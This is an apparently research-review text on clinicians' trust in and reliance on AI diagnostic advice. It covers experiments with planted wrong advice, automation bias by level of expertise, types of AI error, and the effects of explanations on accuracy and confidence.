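A news report from October 2026, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed it came from. This fits the small effects on the non-radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. The weight this result deserves depends on the study's size, because a small study could easily miss a difference of several percentage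 points.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports a survey experiment with a more general audience. Respondents judged health advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source significantly affected how credible they found the advice and whether they thought a person in the scenario should take it, but both effects were small. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the source accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in judgements of credibility and 1 per cent in judgements of whether to take the advice.

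### Why the effect of a label varies

The results may differ partly because some experiments include wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues used the same materials but made some of the advice wrong, and radiologists rated advice labelled AI lower than advice labelled human. In their 2023 article, they compared the two experiments, using only correct advice on X-rays without markings. Advice labelled AI had an average rating of 4.96 in the experiment that included errors and 5.28 in the one that did not. The ratings for advice labelled human were almost the same, at 5.28 and 5.26.

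Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's. If they are right, labels should make little difference while the adviser performs perfectly and more once it makes mistakes. The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups of physicians took part two years apart and were not randomly assigned to an adviser with or without errors. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the meantime, although Gaube and colleagues found no difference between the samples in attitudes or self-reported knowledge that would explain the result.

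The description attached to the label matters too. A doctor who knows only that advice comes from "an AI" has to guess how accurate it is, and may guess very differently from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues stated that both advisers performed at the level of experts, which should remove much of the difference between them. Vinas and colleagues gave no information about the AI's accuracy or testing, and think their participants probably assumed someone had already validated it. A warning that the system was experimental might have led the doctors to pay more attention to their patients' recoveries.

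Experiments also differ in what they compare the AI with. The strep throat experiment compared an unfamiliar AI with a rule that many clinicians already knew and that medical organisations endorse, so the AI's lower trust ratings may reflect unfamiliarity as much as any dislike of AI. Gaube and colleagues compared the AI with an unknown radiologist. They showed each participant only one source, because clinicians who see both may adjust their ratings to fit their opinions about AI.

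Finally, whether a study finds an effect can depend on what clinicians are asked. Gaube and colleagues found that the label affected radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses, but they found no effect on how the radiologists rated the quality of the advice.

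## Experiments on wrong advice and types of error

A clinician can detect wrong advice only by noticing that it fits badly with the image, the patient's history or her own first opinion. If she notices, her confidence in the advice should fall. Her decision confidence may stay the same if she dismisses the advice, or fall if she begins to doubt a judgement that was right. Researchers usually test these effects by planting errors in the advice.

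### Confidence when the advice is wrong

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They later compared their 2023 results with those of this experiment. As in the 2023 study, each suggested diagnosis was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. For each physician, the researchers randomly chose two of the eight cases to come with wrong advice. The same X-ray therefore came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, unlike the images in the eardrum study.

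About 28 per cent of the radiologists gave the correct diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, about 28 per cent gave a wrong diagnosis both times, and the rest were right once. Their accuracy with wrong advice was therefore about 50 per cent, and the same calculation gives 38 per cent for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues report that correct advice improved accuracy by 40 per cent for radiologists and 38 per cent for the others. These are probably percentage points, because relative increases of that size would make the radiologists much less accurate overall than their individual scores suggest. If so, accuracy with correct advice was about 90 per cent for radiologists and 75 per cent for the others. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

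No physician diagnosed the cases without advice, so some of the wrong diagnoses might have occurred anyway. But the wrong advice was randomly assigned, so the difference in diagnoses between physicians given right and wrong advice is an effect of the advice.

Radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice about one point lower than that of right advice, and the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points lower. Both groups were also significantly more confident in their diagnosis when it was correct. Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians often relied on wrong advice but "felt less confident about it".

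The test behind that conclusion compares right and wrong diagnoses rather than right and wrong advice. Based on the accuracy figures above, over a third of the radiologists' wrong diagnoses and more than half of the other physicians' came after correct advice. The result shows that physicians had some sense of when they were right, but it doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered their confidence.

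The ratings are consistent with Choudhury and colleagues' finding that nurses and physicians trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In both experiments, clinicians' doubts about bad advice were often too weak to change the decision.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

The dermatologists in a study by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, deferred much less. The 223 participants judged 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"). They then saw the AI's answer on a similar slider and could change their own. They had read that the AI was 80 per cent accurate, and it was wrong about five images, which the researchers chose at random without regard to difficulty.

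They switched to good advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (a RAIR of 10.04 per cent) and kept their right answers against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (an RSR of 85.6 per cent).

Küper and colleagues describe this as high self-reliance and low reliance on the AI. But an RSR of 85.6 per cent means that dermatologists gave up 14.4 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice. They gave up 10.0 per cent of their wrong answers after right advice, so by this measure they were slightly more willing to follow the AI when it was wrong.

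The scoring may explain this. An answer about a benign lesion counted as right only if the slider was at 40 or below, and an answer about a malignant one only if it was at 61 or above. A dermatologist who first put a benign lesion at 20 could therefore go from right to wrong by moving the slider 21 points, but one who first put it at 80 had to move it 40 points to go from wrong to right. When Küper and colleagues measured how far people moved the slider, dermatologists followed correct advice more than wrong advice, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

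Final accuracy was 65 per cent, one percentage point higher than before the advice. The dermatologists would have reached 79 per cent if they had adopted all of the AI's answers. By being cautious, they avoided most of the planted errors but missed a much larger number of correct diagnoses.

The slider was also the only measure of decision confidence. Küper and colleagues counted a first answer as confident if it lay within 20 points of either end. On average, dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position, whether the AI was right or wrong. At that rate, a dermatologist who rated a benign lesion at 10 and then saw an AI rating of 80 would move to 17. Wrong advice of this kind slightly lowers confidence in a right answer but rarely reverses the answer.

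Nothing in the display could have helped the participants find the errors. The researchers placed every AI answer at a random position 15 to 25 points from the end of the scale, so the wrong answers looked as certain as the right ones.

### Asking doctors whether the AI is right

Clinicians might spot more of an AI system's errors if they were asked to look for them. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians from a department of general medicine in Japan. The physicians read 20 written histories, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The researchers also asked ten of the physicians, for every case, whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. It was on half of the lists.

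| | Diagnosis on the list (100 judgements) | Diagnosis not on the list (100 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians were right in 123 of the 200 judgements (61.5 per cent). They were good at accepting lists that contained the diagnosis but poor at rejecting those that did not, mostly because they said "yes" three quarters of the time. When they said "yes", the list contained the diagnosis only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent across all lists, and when they said "no" they were right 73 per cent of the time.

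The question did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians who answered it were right in 41.5 per cent of cases and the others in 46 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. At the end, all 20 physicians estimated how accurate the AI's lists were. The estimates centred on 72.5 per cent among those who had judged each list and on 45 per cent among the others. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that doctors who judge an AI without any objective indicator may become overconfident in it. This is only a possibility, because each group had ten people and there was no significant difference between them.

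Physicians who judged a list correctly diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for those who misjudged it. A doctor who recognises the disease can look for it on the list, so her medical knowledge would explain both results. The difference therefore does not show that judging the AI led to better diagnoses.

### How expertise changes the effect

In a study from Ankara published in October 2026, expertise changed the effect of a wrong AI risk estimate more than any other factor the researchers examined. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 radiology residents to each judge 15 fictional breast imaging cases, giving 300 evaluations. ChatGPT wrote the cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each report ended with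 a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation. For each case, half the residents saw an estimate that matched the radiologists' opinion and half saw one that contradicted it.

Residents chose a BI-RADS category and a management plan, and then rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5. The median ratings were:

| | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
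| Early-stage residents (years 1–3) | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents (years 4–5) | 5 | 1 |

The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, distinguished right estimates from wrong ones almost completely. The early-stage residents lowered their confidence by only one point, to the middle of the scale, when the estimates were wrong. The early-stage residents' management plans were correct in 77.3 per cent of cases with right estimates and 45.3 per cent with wrong ones, while the advanced residents' accuracy was nearly the same in both (90.7 and 89.3 per cent).

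These ratings measure residents' confidence in the advice, not in their own plans. They may also partly reflect the plan, since a resident who has just contradicted the AI is unlikely to say she believes it. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so someone who knew what the words in the report implied could hardly miss the errors.

Experts did much worse in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table compares the accuracy of each group in the three experiments:

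| Study | Readers | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Non-radiologists | about 75% | about 38% |
| | Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

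More experienced readers were more accurate with wrong advice in all three studies, but in Gaube and colleagues' experiment the radiologists' accuracy fell by as many percentage points as the other physicians'. Accuracy fell by 37 points among very experienced readers of mammograms and hardly at all among advanced residents in Ankara. One likely reason is that the residents worked from written findings instead of images, and a trained reader could classify those without the AI. The radiologists in the other two experiments had to interpret ambiguous images, and a suggestion can change what a person sees in such an image.

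Resisting wrong advice is also less impressive if a clinician ignores right advice too. The advanced residents were about as accurate with right estimates as with wrong ones, so the right estimates may have helped them little. More experienced dermatologists tended to keep more of their right answers and adopt fewer of the AI's corrections, although both effects were very small. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar pattern, in which a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit.

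*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports both sides of this trade-off, using errors that a commercial product actually made. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on MRI scans of 20 brains. They read every scan once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on half the scans. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

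Where the AI had raised a false alarm, the three least experienced readers chose "certainly absent" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three board-certified general radiologists and stayed at 19 for the three neuroradiologists. The scale combines diagnosis with certainty, so a reader who moves from 1 ("certainly absent") to 2 has kept the right diagnosis but lost confidence in it. The least experienced readers also gained the most from the AI, finding 69 per cent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

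### Types of error

Most of these experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, and few compare one kind of wrong advice with another. Gomez and colleagues, whose AI was right about every patient with a sore throat, recommend research on how different types of error affect trust. At least five distinctions could matter:

| Distinction | Example from a chest X-ray tool | How the experiments treated it |
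|---|---|---|
| False positive or false negative | It flags a healthy lung, or clears a diseased one | Researchers planted both, in different patients |
| Isolated or systematic | It misses one tumour, or misses tumours in most patients with a pacemaker | Researchers planted systematic errors without a matching set of isolated ones |
| Obvious or plausible | It reports a fracture in an intact rib, or mistakes an old scar for an infection | Researchers compared cases afterwards |
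| Minor or dangerous | It misses a harmless cyst, or a collapsed lung | The difference overlapped with others |
| Invented or omitted | Its report describes a nodule that isn't there, or leaves out one that is | Researchers planted one kind or the other, without comparing them |

### False positives and false negatives

Researchers cannot test a false positive and a false negative on the same case, because a false positive requires a healthy patient and a false negative requires an ill one. To compare the two errors fairly, they need to know how clinicians judge each group of patients without AI.

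In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw a supposed AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", on each image. One of the researchers had chosen these results, including eight false positives and four false negatives. The analysis covers five radiologists and excludes a sixth, who did not fully believe the cover story.

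| | Without AI | With wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists did not follow up (4 images) | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| Healthy patients whom radiologists sent for CT (8 images) | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the results. Which type of error looks worse depends on the calculation. In the condition with the most errors, false positives rose by 35 percentage points and false negatives by 30, but the odds of a false negative rose about 18-fold and those of a false positive about sixfold. The two sets of images also differed greatly in difficulty. Radiologists working alone almost never missed the four cancers, but they sent half of the eight healthy patients for CT. The AI's wrong advice led them to miss some easy cancers and reinforced their suspicions about some confusing healthy lungs, and neither result shows which type of error is more persuasive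 in general.

Bernstein and colleagues also asked the radiologists to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. The researchers had expected the AI to raise confidence, but found minimal effects. The radiologists made far more mistakes on the 12 images with wrong AI results, and if the finding on confidence also holds for those images, they felt about as sure of their decisions as they did without the AI.

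An older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, examined cancers missed by a program that marks suspicious areas. Of the readers who used the program, 21 per cent reported these cancers, compared with 46 per cent of a separate group who read without it. The cancers were hard to find even without the program, so the absence of a mark can mislead readers about difficult images as well as easy ones.

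In Ankara, the early-stage residents lost more accuracy when the AI underestimated the risk of a malignant case than when it overestimated the risk of a benign one. Their management accuracy on malignant cases was 92 per cent when the AI's estimate was right and 48 per cent when it was too low. On benign cases, it was 76 per cent when the estimate was right and 48 per cent when it was too high. But each percentage comes from about 25 decisions, and the difference between falls of 44 and 28 points could easily be due to chance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no significant difference between malignant and benign cases in how often residents followed the AI's mistakes.

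A clinician can check a false alarm by looking again at the marked spot and deciding that it is a normal vessel, but a missed tumour leaves her with the whole image to search. Readers in the aneurysm study showed little concern about misses because many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to find every aneurysm. Kim and colleagues did not test this assumption with scans on which the product had missed an aneurysm.

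Clinicians may also act on a false alarm they do not believe. Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's positive findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. Bernstein and colleagues found some evidence that this pressure affects behaviour. Radiologists sent 86.0 per cent of the falsely flagged patients for CT when they expected the AI's result to stay in the patient's file, compared with 80.5 per cent when they expected it to be deleted.

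### Isolated and systematic errors

A systematic error affects the same kind of patient every time. Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. If the errors are scattered, a clinician should be 90 per cent confident in every output. If all 100 errors concern the 200 patients over 80, she should be 50 per cent confident in the outputs for those patients and completely confident in the rest. Knowing this pattern lets her use the tool better than she could use a tool with scattered errors, but if she doesn't know it, she will be far too confident in the outputs for her patients over 80.

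Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, deliberately introduced errors of this kind. According to HealthDay (2023), clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two descriptions came without AI, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline. A standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 points from the baseline.

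Explanations did not stop the biased model from misleading clinicians, even when they revealed its fault. The University of Michigan's account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of an explanation that showed the model had relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The researchers deliberately biased one model, but they compared it only with no AI and with a standard model. They would have needed a third model that made as many mistakes at random to test whether a pattern of errors is worse than the same number of scattered ones. Clinicians also saw only a few biased predictions, so they had little chance to detect a pattern. The results concern accuracy, not confidence. A longer experiment with feedback could show whether clinicians lower their confidence only for the affected patients or for all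 patients.

### Obvious and plausible errors

Wrong advice misled physicians more on some of Gaube and colleagues' X-rays than on others. Physicians diagnosed two of the X-rays much more accurately with right advice than with wrong advice. In these two, the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook it. On another X-ray, most physicians reached the right diagnosis whether the advice was right or wrong.

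This comparison is post hoc. A panel of radiologists chose the cases to cover different diseases and levels of difficulty, and nobody set the plausibility of the errors in advance. A physician may follow bad advice about a tumour behind the heart because the advice is plausible, or because she cannot find the tumour herself. To separate these explanations, researchers could write two wrong diagnoses for the same X-ray, one that experts consider a reasonable mistake and one they consider absurd, and randomly assign each physician to see one of them.

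The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its mistakes on hard cases. Errors are least obvious in these cases, and clinicians most want help with them.

Language models may make wrong advice more plausible by expressing it well. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried that AI could make errors while appearing highly certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the persuasive effect of fluent language as a reasonable concern, but the studies it identified had not tested this effect directly.

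### Minor and dangerous errors

As with the doctor who prescribed antibiotics for a doubtful pneumonia, the harm that an error could cause should affect what a clinician does, but not how likely she thinks the error is. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study behaved this way. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they recommended a further MRI scan, which is safe, 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. They recommended an invasive examination of the arteries, which is risky, only once with the AI and once without it. Readers also overwhelmingly agreed that the product should above all avoid missing aneurysms, because a miss could have critical consequences.

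This evidence does not separate how dangerous an error is from whether it is a false positive or a false negative. The missed aneurysm and the malignant breast lesion with a low risk estimate are both false negatives, and both are also the more dangerous type of mistake. An experiment could separate the two factors by planting some false negatives that would delay treatment by a day and others that could kill, in cases that clinicians find equally difficult without help.

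### Invented and omitted information

This distinction matters most for systems that produce lists or text. A missing diagnosis may be harder to notice than a false statement, since the clinician has nothing to contradict. In Sakamoto and colleagues' study, physicians recognised the omission in only 36 per cent of the lists that lacked the correct diagnosis. The system had made these omissions itself, but the researchers deliberately chose ten cases with an omission and ten without.

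*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of false explanations. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons an AI gave for an insulin dose and matched them with the wrong contributions. Experts removed any combination that might fit a rare but real patient. The doctors did not know the reasons were false. The researchers scored the effect on a scale that combines dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so a change in the score alone would not show which of the two had changed.

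The two studies differ in the disease, the task and the kind of AI, so they cannot show whether inventions or omissions mislead doctors more. A direct comparison would use two faulty summaries of the same patient record. One summary would add a normal test result that the patient never had and that counts against a diagnosis, and the other would leave out an abnormal result that supports that diagnosis.

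### Errors planted in language-model advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so the physicians should have been unusually alert to errors. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the others received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

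Physicians who received the faulty versions scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Only three of the six recommendations they received contained errors. If those errors did not affect performance on the other three cases, first-choice accuracy was about 37 points lower on the faulty ones.

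That figure combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received for the same patients. A group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the faulty advice was therefore probably larger than the average suggests.

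*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors, but this time every physician received them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced these ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

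The main outcomes in both trials were scores for the physicians' reasoning or diagnoses, which do not measure confidence. A physician who rejected an answer marked with a red light may have lost confidence in it, or may have checked it because the display prompted her to. The traffic-light trial also tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so either could have produced the gain. The light is the more likely cause because it differed between good and bad recommendations, while the benchmark figure was the same for both.

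The warnings may work less well on a language model's own mistakes. A person had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models were not especially likely to repeat them. But different language models learn from much of the same text. If ChatGPT misjudges an unusual patient, the other three may do the same and give the wrong diagnosis a green light.

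## Experiments on explanations and wording

A red traffic light warns a physician that a recommendation may be wrong but doesn't show her where the mistake is. An explanation might help her find it. If a pneumonia tool shows that its output was based on an old scar, a doctor who recognises the scar can reject the output. Wording could also matter, because an instruction to prescribe antibiotics may be harder to question than a report of a suspicious shadow.

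### What clinicians see

| Explanation | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colour over the part of an X-ray that most influenced the output | What the model detected there |
| Weights of input factors | "White cell count +30 points, fever +20 points" | Whether the model weighed the factors correctly |
| Similar cases | Earlier X-rays with confirmed pneumonia | Whether the patient resembles them in the ways that matter |
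| Counterfactual | "With a normal white cell count, the result would be 'no pneumonia'" | Whether the model is right to change its answer at that point |
| Written reasons | "The fever and the shadow in the right lung suggest pneumonia" | Whether these reasons produced the answer |

All five examples are local explanations, because they concern one patient. A global explanation describes the system as a whole, for example by listing the factors it generally relies on.

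Developers often calculate the weights as Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a model puts the risk of pneumonia at 10 per cent for a patient with neither fever nor a high white cell count, 20 per cent with fever alone, 30 per cent with the high count alone, and 60 per cent with both. Fever adds 10 points without the high count and 30 points with it, so its weight is the average, 20. The high count adds 20 points without fever and 40 with it, so its weight is 30. The two weights add up to the 50-point difference between a patient with both signs and one with neither, whether or not 60 per cent is a sensible prediction.

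Predictions from images are harder to explain. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a heat map shows which areas of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which features in those areas mattered. A counterfactual for an image requires a second model to generate an altered version of the scan, which may not be medically plausible.

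### Why a wrong answer can have a plausible explanation

An explanation may misrepresent the model. According to the review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, displays of the words to which a language model "attends" do not always match the words that influenced its output. A written explanation can also come from a different system, as when a language model explains a risk score that another model calculated.

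An explanation can accurately show what a tool relied on and still be unhelpful. If the tool mistakes a scar for an infection, an accurate heat map highlights the scar. A doctor who also thinks the scar looks like an infection will find the map convincing and become more confident in a wrong answer.

How much she should learn from a plausible explanation depends on how often wrong answers come with one too. Suppose a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of its right answers have an explanation that the doctor finds plausible:

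| Wrong answers with a plausible explanation | Chance the answer is right if the explanation is plausible | Chance it is right if the explanation is implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 33% |
| 70% | 84% | 57% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the explanation contains no information about whether the answer is right, so a doctor who feels surer after reading it is overconfident. The problem was worse in Jabbour's study, where a biased model misled clinicians even when an explanation showed that its reasoning was irrelevant.

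### Mixed results for trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, published by March 2023, that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three reported no effect, and two reported that the effect depended on the explanation.

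The five positive results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI results easier to understand were more inclined to trust and use them. This may show only that people who like AI also think they understand it. In another study, about 70 per cent of the pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this result is self-reported and has no comparison group that saw no explanations. A third paper does not clearly state how many clinicians took part.

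The studies that found no effect also vary. One had two participants. Two others measured confidence rather than trust in the sense used here. One of these was Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment, in which some physicians saw the suggested diagnosis marked on the X-ray. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the markings significantly improved the non-radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.042) but not the radiologists' (p = 0.12). The markings had no significant effect on either group's confidence in the final diagnosis.

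The two mixed results came from Naiseh and colleagues, who studied physicians and pharmacists making decisions about cancer drugs. In the larger study, 41 practitioners found explanations based on similar cases or counterfactuals easier to understand than other kinds. They accepted recommendations more readily when given an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. In the earlier study, some participants skipped the explanations because they were long or seemed redundant, and others read them to find support for what they already thought.

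### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation more directly. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They saw only the images in the first stage, the images and a model's estimate in the second, and the images, the estimate and an explanation in the third. The stages were at least 24 hours apart.

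The model compared parts of each image with parts of images from its training data, and its explanation showed the parts that matched. The researchers removed the less important comparisons so that four comparisons accounted for an average of 80 per cent of the model's reasoning.

| | No AI | Estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
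| Decision confidence (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The model's estimates reduced the error significantly, and the explanations reduced it further, but not significantly (p = 0.6). That test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. Nicolson and colleagues published each person's results, and pairing these across the two stages gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 4.5-day reduction in error to a 1.7-day increase. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but ten people are too few to tell.

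Nicolson and colleagues report that decision confidence rose significantly at both steps, but the evidence is weaker than their p-values suggest. With ten pairs of averages, the test they used cannot produce a p-value below about 0.002, yet they report one far below 0.001 for the first step. They must have tested the individual ratings, treating 650 ratings from ten people as independent. The second rise, of 0.06 points with p = 0.014, might not be significant in a test that accounted for ratings coming from the same people. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice could have produced that rise, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists.

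If anything, trust fell. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" dropped from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although neither change was significant. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes were often unrelated to the test image. Another wrote that they needed no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six participants had smaller errors with explanations and four had larger ones, with changes ranging from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, in which doctors' reports of how useful they found explanations did not predict how much the explanations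 influenced their prescriptions.

Participants who found the explanations helpful also used the middle confidence rating less in the third stage and gave more 2s and 4s. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these participants were calibrating their confidence. That would be a benefit, but the wider spread of ratings shows calibration only if the estimates rated 4 were more accurate than those rated 2.

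Sonographers normally measure the fetal head and consult a growth chart, so they were not used to estimating age by eye. They had little experience to help them judge the model's comparisons. They also had good reason to defer to the model, because its error was only 9.4 days. Radiologists reading chest X-rays are better able to check an explanation.

### Marked regions and typical images

An experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight patients from Gaube and colleagues' set with advice from a simulated AI called ChestAId, which was right about six patients and wrong about two chosen at random.

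Half of the design concerned the type of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the region of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. The researchers called the box a local explanation and the typical example a global one because, they said, the example shows how the tool makes decisions in general. But physicians saw a particular example for each patient, so the "global" explanation was close to an explanation by similar cases.

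| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, diagnoses were slightly worse with boxes, but that difference could easily be chance, and each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Taken at face value, these results mean that boxes would improve diagnoses overall for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time, because they add 7.5 points when the advice is right and subtract 2.5 when it is wrong. Neither explanation did much to prevent errors, since about three quarters of the diagnoses after wrong advice were wrong.

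The box probably helped by showing doctors where to look, which is useful even to a doctor who has no interest in how the model works. For a patient with a broken rib, 64 per cent of physicians made the right diagnosis with a box around the fracture and 46 per cent with a typical example. For a collapsed right lung, which was easier to diagnose, 97 per cent were right with either.

Physicians were more confident in their diagnosis after correct advice than after incorrect advice, but their confidence did not differ significantly between the two explanations. It also did not depend on the certainty the tool displayed, which the researchers drew at random from 65 to 94 per cent. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw a box were more accurate than those who saw the other explanation, but apparently no more confident.

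Displayed certainty did seem to affect accuracy in combination with the type of explanation. When the advice was right, non-radiologists were more accurate with boxes than with typical examples only if certainty was at least 80 per cent, and radiologists only if it was lower. This result needs repeating, because it depends on an interaction between three factors with an adjusted p-value of 0.04. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the percentage, because the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more classic examples at high certainty, which made the explanations themselves better.

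The researchers also measured "simple trust", which they defined as how quickly a physician agreed with the advice. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, and they described it as "reliance without verification". Speed is poor evidence of that, because checking one marked spot takes less time than comparing two whole X-rays. A doctor could agree sooner after checking just as carefully.

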